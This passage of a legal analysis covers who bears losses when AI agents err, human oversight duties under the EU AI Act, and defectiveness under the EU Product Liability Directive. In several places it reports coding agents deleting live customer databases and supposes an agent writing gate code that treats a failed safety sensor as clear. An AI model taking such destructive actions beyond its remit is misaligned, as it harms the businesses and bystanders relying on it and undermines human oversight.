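Banks have begun to address the same problem as owners of systems that agents reach. In October 2026 several outlets reported that JPMorgan would leave customers to bear their agents' losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) described a warning that these losses would fall on customers who give an agent their login details. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) is more cautious. The warning was spoken on an earnings call on 13 October and was not a contract term. Executives said only that customers *might* be liable when an agent logs in as them and does something they did not want.

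JPMorgan has mainly responded by keeping outside agents out. A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, that when the bank detects third-party agents, it does not allow them to enter accounts with customers' credentials. Wells Fargo did change its contract. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reported that from 24 November the bank's online banking terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, including the agents' mistakes.

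Federal rules on electronic transfers give banks some support. If a customer gives someone a password, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It is unclear how this applies to software. The rules and the bank's terms determine how the customer and the bank divide the loss, but not whether the agent's supplier should reimburse the customer.

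A bank password is much like Crane's access token because it lets the agent do everything the customer can do. According to EconoTimes, some banks are allowing or considering connections that let an agent view an account but not move money. An agent with view-only access cannot make a bad transfer, even if the customer isn't paying attention.

### A bug that injures a stranger

The position changes once faulty code gets into a physical product. Suppose a developer at a company that makes motorized driveway gates asks a coding agent to write the software that closes them. The gate should stop if a sensor detects someone in the way. The agent's code does this, but if the sensor does not respond, the code treats the path as clear.

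The developer reads the code and runs the tests, which all pass because none of them disconnects the sensor. The company sells 5,000 gates. A year later, water gets into one sensor, and the gate closes on a courier and breaks her arm.

The gate company is the maker. The courier does not have to show that software is a product, because a gate is plainly one. She has a physical injury, so the economic loss rule does not apply, and she never agreed to the coding agent's terms. Her lawyer can also propose an alternative design that costs almost nothing, in which the gate stops whenever the sensor fails to respond.

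The developer oversaw the coding agent, but in the courier's claim the developer's review is part of how the company made the gate. The company cannot avoid strict liability by showing that the review was careful, just as the seller of the crooked camera could not rely on its supplier's inspections. If the company instructs the homeowner to watch the gate as it closes, the homeowner oversees the gate, and a court would have to decide how far the company could rely on the homeowner's oversight.

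The courier would find it harder to sue the agent's supplier. Under the Third Restatement, the seller of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product. The faulty code is arguably a component, but the supplier would say that it sold a tool, which the gate company used to make its own component. The supplier may never have known that the code was for a gate. That defense seems good for a general-purpose agent, but weaker for one advertised for writing safety controls.

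Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The courier would then not need to propose a better design for the agent, but she would still have to show that the inadequate data led to the missing check. In Europe she could sue the supplier more easily, since the new directive treats a company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, as a manufacturer.

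If the gate company pays the courier $200,000, it may want the supplier to contribute. Its contract with the supplier probably limits that claim to a year's fees.

### Who can make the action safe

Suppliers can reasonably argue that only the user knows the system at risk. An agent that finds two similarly named databases may have no reliable way to tell which one the business depends on. The user can name them clearly, keep the live database's password off the development computer, and store a backup elsewhere. Blocking every deletion would make the agent useless for clearing out test data, and asking the user to approve each one would add to approval fatigue.

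This argument is strongest for an agent that a developer installs on a computer the supplier has never seen. It is much weaker for Replit, which supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, and could separate live data from test data for every customer at once. In the PocketOS case, Railway controlled the backups and Cursor did not. The company best able to prevent a loss may therefore be the one that runs the database, even if another company's agent made the error.

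Suppliers can also choose safe defaults without knowing anything about a particular customer. An agent can start with no access to live systems, so that the user has to grant it deliberately. A host can keep deleted data for a week before erasing it. Such a delay may do more good than a prompt. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected about 14% of dangerous commands. Suppose agents request 100 mistaken deletions, and owners would notice 90% of them within a week:

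| Safeguard | Permanent losses |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Prompt only | 86 |
| One-week delay only | 10 |
| Both | About 9 |

The 90% figure is invented, and a company that can recover its data may still lose a day's business. But the owner needs far less vigilance to notice that the customer records are gone than to spot a wrong name in the forty-first command they are asked to approve that morning.

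A delay cannot undo everything, since nobody can recall a leaked password and a bank may not be able to get a payment back. For actions like these, the supplier has to limit in advance what the agent can do. Hong describes such limits at Scalable Capital, a German bank that opened its investment platform to AI assistants in August 2026. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

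## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Scalable Capital chose its own limits on what an AI assistant can do with a customer's money, but European Union law will soon require human oversight of some other AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, places most of its demands on systems it classes as *high-risk*. Article 14 requires providers, the Act's term for makers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them.

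An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess before sale. It can also be high-risk because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the market are high-risk.

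### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, requires in paragraph 1 that the system be designed, including with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

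Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might stop a dosing program from showing a dose until the doctor confirms the patient's weight. If the provider instead specifies that a pharmacist should check unusual doses, the hospital, as deployer, has to assign one.

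Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples are for the dosing program:

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for a doctor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Knowing that the program cannot tell pounds from kilograms |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training that includes some wrong doses |
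| Interpret the output correctly | Seeing the weight and formula behind each dose |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Entering a different dose without asking anyone's permission |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switching the program off and calculating doses by hand |

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each reviewer rejects 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, 4% of false matches get past both, compared with 20% for one reviewer. The real figure would probably be higher, because a close lookalike can fool both. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate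 in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Design, instructions and staff

Other articles limit how far a provider can rely on the overseer. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be acceptable. American courts that follow comment l of the Third Restatement also prefer a safer design to a warning. Since the dosing program could easily check the unit of weight, its provider should not rely on doctors to catch a wrong unit.

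The provider must also consider the training it can expect users to have and the likely context of use, so a provider that knows hospital doctors are busy has to plan for that.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous, and the oversight measures, including any tools for interpreting its output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, if they control them, and suspend use if they have reason to think that following the instructions creates a serious risk. They may organize their own staff and resources as they choose when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

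A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The Act gives injured people no compensation, but a breach can support a claim under the Product Liability Directive.

### When human review takes a system out of the high-risk class

In the United States, a doctor's independent review can help take software out of device regulation. Human review can have a similar effect in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also meet one of four conditions:

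- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Suppose an interviewer scores 20 candidates, and a tool then flags two scores that look out of line with earlier ones. If someone reconsiders both scores before changing either, the tool may meet the third condition. A tool that scores the candidates first and asks the interviewer to approve the result cannot meet it, because it has no completed human assessment to check. A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them automatically.

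According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because it does not change what the system is for. Angene (2026) adds in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a recruitment tool that materially influences decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

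Laux and Ruschemeier still see a gap, because Article 6 doesn't define "proper human review" or explain how anyone would verify it, and because people may rely too heavily on a tool that is only supposed to support them. The provider also decides for itself whether its system falls outside the high-risk class. It has to document its reasoning, register the system and show the documents to an authority on request, but nobody has to approve the decision in advance. A provider can thus use human review to take its system out of the high-risk class, and then no longer has to meet the rules meant to make human review effective.

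### Which products Article 14 covers, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Product | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical AI that needs outside assessment | Yes, under current law | 2 August 2028 |
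| AI safety component in machinery | No, but machinery law must include similar rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Driver assistance | No, type-approval law governs it | – |
| Coding agent | Usually not | – |

Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the type-approval laws for vehicles. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products under that section, and Article 14 is not one of them. The main rules on driver monitoring are still those in UN Regulation 171, although the EU intends to add requirements like Article 14's to its vehicle laws eventually. Even if Article 26 covered cars, it would not require training for people driving for private purposes, because they are not deployers.

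Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Software development is not one of them, so Article 14 would not have applied to the coding agent that deleted the live customer database. A provider could bring a coding agent into the high-risk class by marketing it for a listed use, such as filtering job applications.

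Medical devices stayed in Section A, where the high-risk rules apply in full. The dosing program would probably be covered, because EU device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. MedTech Europe, an industry body, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into each sector's laws, but that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, prevailed with its plan to apply both sets of rules.

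Two changes could weaken Article 14 for medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law and other Section A laws already provide equivalent protection, and it may limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply in those areas. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the devices would no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Device makers may therefore spend money preparing for rules that never apply to them.

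Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption's importance will depend on which software updates count as significant changes.

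The Act relies on *harmonised standards*, technical documents that turn its general requirements into specific ones. Authorities presume that a provider that follows such a standard complies with the requirements it covers. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to a guide by Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025).

The Commission's guidelines on classification were due in February 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026). It must also write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which include the oversight rules.

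### Does the oversight have to work?

A provider could argue that Article 14 concerns only the system's design, because it requires that people be *able* to oversee the system and that the design *enable* them to remain aware of automation bias. On this reading, a clear screen, an override button and a paragraph about automation bias would satisfy the article, even if no overseer ever caught an error. This reading is close to the attentive-overseer test.

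Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading. They argue that because Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, a provider must check whether its measures to raise awareness work. If overseers keep accepting wrong outputs, that could be evidence that the provider or the deployer has breached its duty.

The Act's wording on automation bias is a problem for Laux and Ruschemeier's view, because it requires awareness of the bias and not a reduction in it. An overseer can know about the bias and still accept a wrong dose. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge the difficulty and ask whether the Act should regulate the bias directly. They also suggest that the harmonised standards refer to the latest research, so that providers would have to keep up with it.

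The provider controls some causes of automation bias, including the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls others, including workload, staffing and much of the training. Article 14 mentions the bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must address the causes they control. That seems right, since otherwise nobody would have to address an impossible workload.

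The Act's references to proportionate measures give providers a reasonable defense. No interface can keep a tired person alert, and a provider cannot supervise its customers' staff. Efforts to counter automation bias can also teach overseers to distrust the system and reject correct outputs, which costs the deployer money and can harm the people whose cases it decides. Researchers are still unsure which remedies work.

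But proportionality limits how much a provider has to do, and it is hard to see how a measure with no effect could be proportionate to a serious risk. On the most convincing reading, which falls between the two positions, the Act requires the provider to design oversight that ordinary staff can carry out in the conditions the provider should expect. It also requires the deployer to provide those conditions, but it does not guarantee any particular catch rate. The references to foreseeable misuse in Article 14 and to the context of use in Article 9 support this reading, which is close to the actual-overseer test. Courts are unlikely to settle the question before the rules apply.

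### Testing compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight is effective. One is a checklist, which an auditor could use to check whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist audit costs little, but a system could pass every item even if its overseers catch no errors.

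The alternative is to observe overseers at work and measure how many errors they detect and correctly override. This comes close to measuring the catch rate, but it takes time and expertise in psychology, and the result may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear when to repeat the test, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist's answers are unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and small companies would be unsure whether theirs did.

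AESIA's non-binding guide suggests a way to run such a test. The provider adds a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see how staff respond. In one example, a system for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, which the doctor has to notice and correct. The mode works only in a test environment, so no patient receives the wrong dose. Like Anthropic's study with planted commands, this test would produce a figure that a regulator could use, though it might overstate how many errors staff catch in ordinary work.

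Proving afterwards that automation bias affected a particular decision is hard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely reveals a bias, so courts would probably depend on experts who examine the working conditions, including the time stamps on each review.

In fields such as hiring, people may disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that wants every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Its tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer also has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies less on fixed percentages, and so cannot tell from a missed target alone whether the tool was unfair.

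### A recruiter with ten seconds per file

Suppose a company uses a tool to score 3,000 job applications, and the tool recommends rejecting 2,400 of them. A recruiter spends ten seconds reviewing each recommended rejection, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total.

The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters job applications. The recruiter's review does not change this, because the tool's score comes before any human assessment and influences the outcome, and because scoring applicants from their personal data is likely to count as profiling.

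If Article 14 concerned only the design, the provider could comply by supplying a clear screen, an override button and a warning about automation bias. If the oversight also has to be workable, compliance depends on the kind of review the provider planned for. The provider has a good case if its instructions call for about two minutes per file and the screen shows which parts of the application led to the score, but a poor one if it advertised that one recruiter could clear 360 files an hour.

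The employer is in a weaker position than a careful provider. Its recruiter may be competent, trained and free to overrule the tool, but Article 26 also requires the employer to give the recruiter the necessary support, which should include enough time. The Act lets deployers organize their own resources to implement the provider's oversight measures, so that freedom is a poor excuse for an employer that fails to carry out those measures.

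Ten seconds is sometimes enough. If the tool rejects an applicant for a nursing job because they have no nursing license, a recruiter can check that in ten seconds. Checking a low score for "communication skills" would take much longer.

A forced-error test could show how much the extra time is worth. Suppose 120 of the 2,400 rejections are wrong, and that in tests recruiters catch 10% of such errors in ten seconds and 60% in two minutes:

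| Time per file | Total time | Wrong rejections caught | Wrong rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 hours 40 minutes | 12 | 108 |
| 2 minutes | 80 hours | 72 | 48 |

The longer review would take about 73 more hours and correct 60 more errors, or a little over an hour for each additional wrongful rejection corrected. That seems proportionate when someone may lose the chance of a job. A quicker option would be to review only the 600 rejections closest to the cutoff, for two minutes each, which would take 20 hours but miss good candidates with very low scores.

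Applicants may be able to object before December 2027, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the provider and deployer comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. A rejected applicant could therefore argue that the tool's score in effect decided the outcome if the recruiter reviewed it for only ten seconds, even though the recruiter had the authority to overrule it.

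## Defectiveness under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, holds manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, when a defective product injures someone. It settles that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or is used over the internet. An injured cyclist or patient may have a claim under the directive, but a rejected job applicant does not, because it does not compensate people for discrimination or a lost job.

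### Which countries are ready

Member states have to pass national laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps, and five that had made no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany passed its law in October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

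If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The court would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

Products already on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules, so those rules will apply to many cars for years. But if a large software update changes a car's performance in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the risk, the car may count as a new product from the date of the update. For example, a car sold in 2025 that gains hands-free driving in 2027 might come under the new directive.

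### What the public is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", or that EU or national law requires. According to recital 30, the standard is what the public at large may expect. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a directive's articles. They guide courts but do not bind them.)

The Directive's test is based on the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, while the consumer expectations test in Kansas is based on the ordinary buyer. The public at large includes cyclists, who never saw the car's manual. A maker that publishes a high failure rate may lower what drivers expect of the car, but that doesn't mean the public has to accept a car that often runs stop signs, because the test depends on what people are entitled to expect.

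Article 7 also does not require the claimant to propose a safer design, though a lawyer would surely mention one if it were available, such as a design that adds a $40 driver monitor.

Judges must consider all the circumstances, including nine that Article 7 lists. The product's presentation and instructions tend to help the maker of a supervised product, while its reasonably foreseeable use tends to help the claimant. The other seven can also involve the overseer:

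| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability to learn or gain new features | After an update, the car misses different signs from the ones its driver has learned to watch for |
| Other products likely to be used with it | A hospital's records system sends the dosing program some weights in pounds |
| When the product left the maker's control | The maker can still update the car after learning that drivers look away |
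| Safety requirements | Rules on driver monitoring |
| Recalls and similar measures | A recall over weak controls on misuse, like Autopilot's in 2023 |
| Needs of the intended users | Night doctors have little time to check a dose |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | A sepsis alarm stays silent |

The control factor is especially important for software because a maker that can still send updates keeps control of the product after the sale. It cannot escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect. A recall is evidence of a defect but does not create a presumption of one. Releasing a better product also does not prove that an older one was defective, so a maker can add an eye-tracking camera to next year's cars without conceding that this year's are unsafe.

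### Recital 31 and the user who stops concentrating

Recital 31 of the European Union's directive bears most directly on overseers. It states that a warning "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". Foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behavior of a machine user who loses concentration.

The driver who glanced at the shop window fits that description closely. On this reading, the directive applies the actual-overseer test. The public is entitled to expect a car to be safe with drivers whose attention sometimes wanders, even if the manual forbids inattention. Justice Abrams took much the same view of momentary inadvertence in the garbage truck case.

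Makers can credibly reply that instructions appear in Article 7 itself, and a recital cannot override an article. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make an "otherwise defective" product safe, but the instructions help decide whether the product is defective in the first place. If a maker sells a dosing program as a calculator whose results a pharmacist must check, the public is arguably entitled to a safe dose from the program and the pharmacist together, rather than from the program alone. The intended users also matter, because the maker of a program for doctors can assume medical training that a patient lacks.

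Recital 31 also excludes some misuse that a maker could foresee, such as a driver hanging a weight on the steering wheel and going to sleep.

This reply is a good argument against the output test because it shows that a court must give the overseer some weight, but it does not establish that the court must assume a perfect overseer. Nearly every machine comes with instructions to pay attention, so if the instructions were decisive, the example about lost concentration would have no effect. Both factors matter if the instructions define the overseer's job and foreseeable use determines how well the court assumes people do it. That is close to the actual-overseer test, except that the court leaves out unreasonable misuse. Reading messages for a mile while driving could count as either foreseeable use or unreasonable misuse, and no court has yet had to decide where the boundary is.

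### The presumptions in Article 10

The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. The maker may rebut every presumption:

| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required |
| A defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred |
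| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what is missing is likely |

The disclosure rule could help claimants get the data they usually lack under the actual-overseer test. Once the cyclist has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Recital 42 extends this to documents the maker would have to compile, such as a count of how often drivers ignored an alert. If Tesla had withheld crash data in a European case as it did in *Benavides*, the court could have presumed that the car was defective.

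The malfunction rule helps claimants less than it appears to. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and the rule covers use beyond what the maker intended or the design suggests only if that use comes from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Drivers predictably pick up their phones, but in most of Europe it is illegal to hold one at the wheel. The maker could therefore argue that the presumption of defectiveness does not apply to a driver like George McGee, even though recital 31 lets the court consider lapses of concentration when it decides whether the car is defective. The cyclist could answer that riding past a stop sign is an ordinary circumstance.

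The rule on causation might help the victims in the earlier example who would lose in Florida because a driver monitor would have prevented only four of ten crashes. In Europe, a victim who had proved that the missing monitor was a defect could argue that being hit while the driver looks away is typical of that defect. If the court agreed, the maker would have to show that this driver would have crashed anyway. The maker would reply that a defect behind four crashes in ten is not their typical cause. That reply might succeed because, under recital 47, courts should look mainly at similar cases. If a monitor would have prevented six of the ten crashes, the victim's position would be much stronger.

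American patients have often lost in court because they could not identify the flaw in the software. Under recital 48, a claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system or prove how difficult that would be. If proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely", whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the rule that member states cannot make the directive stricter or laxer.

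### When a breach of the AI Act counts

Suppose a hospital's dosing program shows doctors a dose but not the body weight or formula used to calculate it, and a patient receives an overdose. If Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the program, the patient can argue that doctors had no way to interpret its output correctly, and that the court should presume a defect.

Article 14 very probably counts as a mandatory safety requirement, because a provider must meet it before selling a high-risk system. Its aims include preventing risks to health, so it is also meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered.

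The patient would have more trouble proving the breach, because it is unsettled whether Article 14 requires oversight that works in practice. If it does, the patient could ask for the provider's tests of overseers and use a low catch rate as evidence.

The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that doctors nearly always checked the weight elsewhere and that the program was safe as they used it. It could also dispute causation if this doctor approved doses without opening them. But complying with Article 14 would not be a complete defense, because safety requirements are only one factor under Article 7. Compliance excuses a maker only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

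A breach of Article 26 does not trigger the presumption, which applies only when the *product* fails to comply. Suppose the program shows everything a doctor needs, but the hospital gives one doctor 400 doses to check in a shift. The hospital may be in breach, but the patient would have to sue it under national law and would usually have to prove negligence.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with evidence in such lawsuits, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025 (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). Lawmakers are now split over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

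The hospital's staffing could still matter in a claim against the maker. If many hospitals staff their wards this way, hurried approval is a reasonably foreseeable use of the program.

The AI Act's duties also start later than the directive. Article 14 will not apply to most medical AI until August 2028, so for nearly 20 months a patient cannot use it to establish a presumption. The wait could be longer for models already on sale by then. Meanwhile, the patient can rely on existing device law and on the directive's other presumptions and its Article 7. The patient's lawyer might also cite Article 14 as a sign of what the public can already expect, but the maker would reply that lawmakers deliberately postponed the duty.

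Article 14 does not cover cars, but UN Regulation 171 could have a similar effect where EU law makes the regulation mandatory. It requires a car to ask an inattentive driver to look at the road within five seconds. If the car waited ten, it would not comply, and the cyclist could ask the court to presume a defect.

### The Florida damages under EU rules

Under Article 13, the maker still owes the victim the full amount if a third party, such as the human overseer, contributed to the damage by an act or omission. But a court may reduce or refuse the award if the victim was at fault.

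The driver is a third party to the cyclist, as the doctor is to the patient. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the $129 million in compensation. Under the directive, the plaintiffs could have claimed the whole sum from Tesla. Tesla could then have pursued McGee, the driver, under national law, for up to $86.43 million if the court divided the fault the same way.

Suppose the driver can pay only $1 million. The compensation, in millions of dollars, would work out as follows:

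| | Florida | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Maker pays the victims | 42.57 | 129 |
| Driver pays the victims | 1 | 0 |
| Victims receive | 43.57 | 129 |
| Driver reimburses the maker | 0 | 1 |
| Maker's final cost | 42.57 | 128 |

If the driver cannot pay their share, the victims lose that money in Florida, but the maker must cover it under the directive. The table leaves out the $200 million in punitive damages, which have no equivalent under the directive. On these figures, Tesla would have owed three times as much compensation in Europe but less money in total. A European court would also be unlikely to award $129 million, because national law determines compensation for pain and suffering, and awards are generally far lower than in the United States.

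The driver's insurer would often pay first. The directive allows an insurer that has taken over the victim's rights to claim against the maker.

Article 13 makes the finding of a defect more important than it is in Florida. A maker whose car is found defective in Florida can still avoid paying two-thirds of the compensation by blaming the driver. When a bystander sues under the Directive, the driver's conduct helps the maker only if the court finds, because of it, that the car was not defective or that the defect did not contribute to the crash.

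An injured driver is in a weaker position. If McGee had been hurt and lost $1 million, a court might have reduced his award by 67% to $330,000, or given him nothing, since Article 13 contains no formula for reducing damages. The driver's lapse could help prove that the car was defective and then also reduce his damages. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let a manufacturer blame John Bexiga in this way, but the directive permits it.

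A court may also hold another person's fault against the victim if the victim is responsible for that person. Suppose a farmer tells an employee to watch a self-steering tractor, the employee dozes off, and the tractor runs over the farmer's foot. Depending on national law, the employee's lapse could reduce the farmer's award.

Under Article 15, no contract can limit what the maker owes an injured person. A clause that makes the driver responsible for every maneuver may affect how a court views the product's presentation, but it cannot cap the damages. The maker and a hospital can still agree on which of them ultimately pays a patient's claim.

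### Losses the directive leaves out

Article 15 will not help most companies that lose data to a coding agent, because only natural persons can claim and the directive covers few of their losses. The directive excludes property that its owner uses only for work, and any data that someone uses even partly for work. If a faulty agent wipes a freelancer's laptop, she can claim for her family photos unless she can restore them from a backup for free. She cannot claim for an address book that lists both friends and clients. If the fault had ruined the laptop itself, she could have claimed for it even though she also works on it.

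The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA notes. Someone whose AI agent sends €5,000 to the wrong account would have to rely on the contract or on other national law.

Recital 13 also complicates claims about code, because software is a product but "the mere source code of software" is information, like the text of an e-book. In the driveway gate example, the courier can claim against the gate company because the running software is part of the gate. If she claimed against the coding agent's supplier, the supplier would say that its agent delivered only source code. She would answer that the defective product is the agent, not the text it wrote. Her answer is reasonable, but under the recital software can cause damage "through its execution", and here the gate was executing the code. An agent that deletes family photos is an easier case, since the damage comes from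 running the agent itself.

Article 11 also contains a state-of-the-art defense. A maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That means the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the maker knew, for as long as the maker controls the product. If researchers discover a flaw in 2028 while the maker is still sending updates, the defense will probably fail for injuries after that.

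Member states may remove this defense. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. The defense might protect a maker whose model fails in a way that no known test could have revealed. It is unlikely to protect a maker whose design depends on unbroken human attention, a weakness Bainbridge described in 1983.

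## Whether nominal oversight shifts blame without reducing risk

Under the new European directive, a maker still owes an injured bystander the full amount if an overseer missed the product's error. Critics of human oversight believe that law and public opinion usually work the other way. They worry most about *nominal oversight*, meaning oversight by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to catch errors. Their argument runs as follows:

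1. Some overseers cannot catch the errors they are supposed to catch.
2. When one of those errors does harm, people blame the overseer anyway.
3. The maker or deployer then has less reason to make the product safer.
4. So adding the overseer does not reduce the risk.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

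One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later criticized the plant's management and control room, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

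In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part. Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots. As in the attentive-overseer test, they treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

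These cases support the claim about blame, and Three Mile Island also supports the claim that some overseers cannot do the job. But Elish chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how often operators take the blame, and the article is about public perception, not legal liability. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and they largely escaped blame. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators probably run the greatest risk of blame when the news breaks before anyone has investigated.

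*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies required. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

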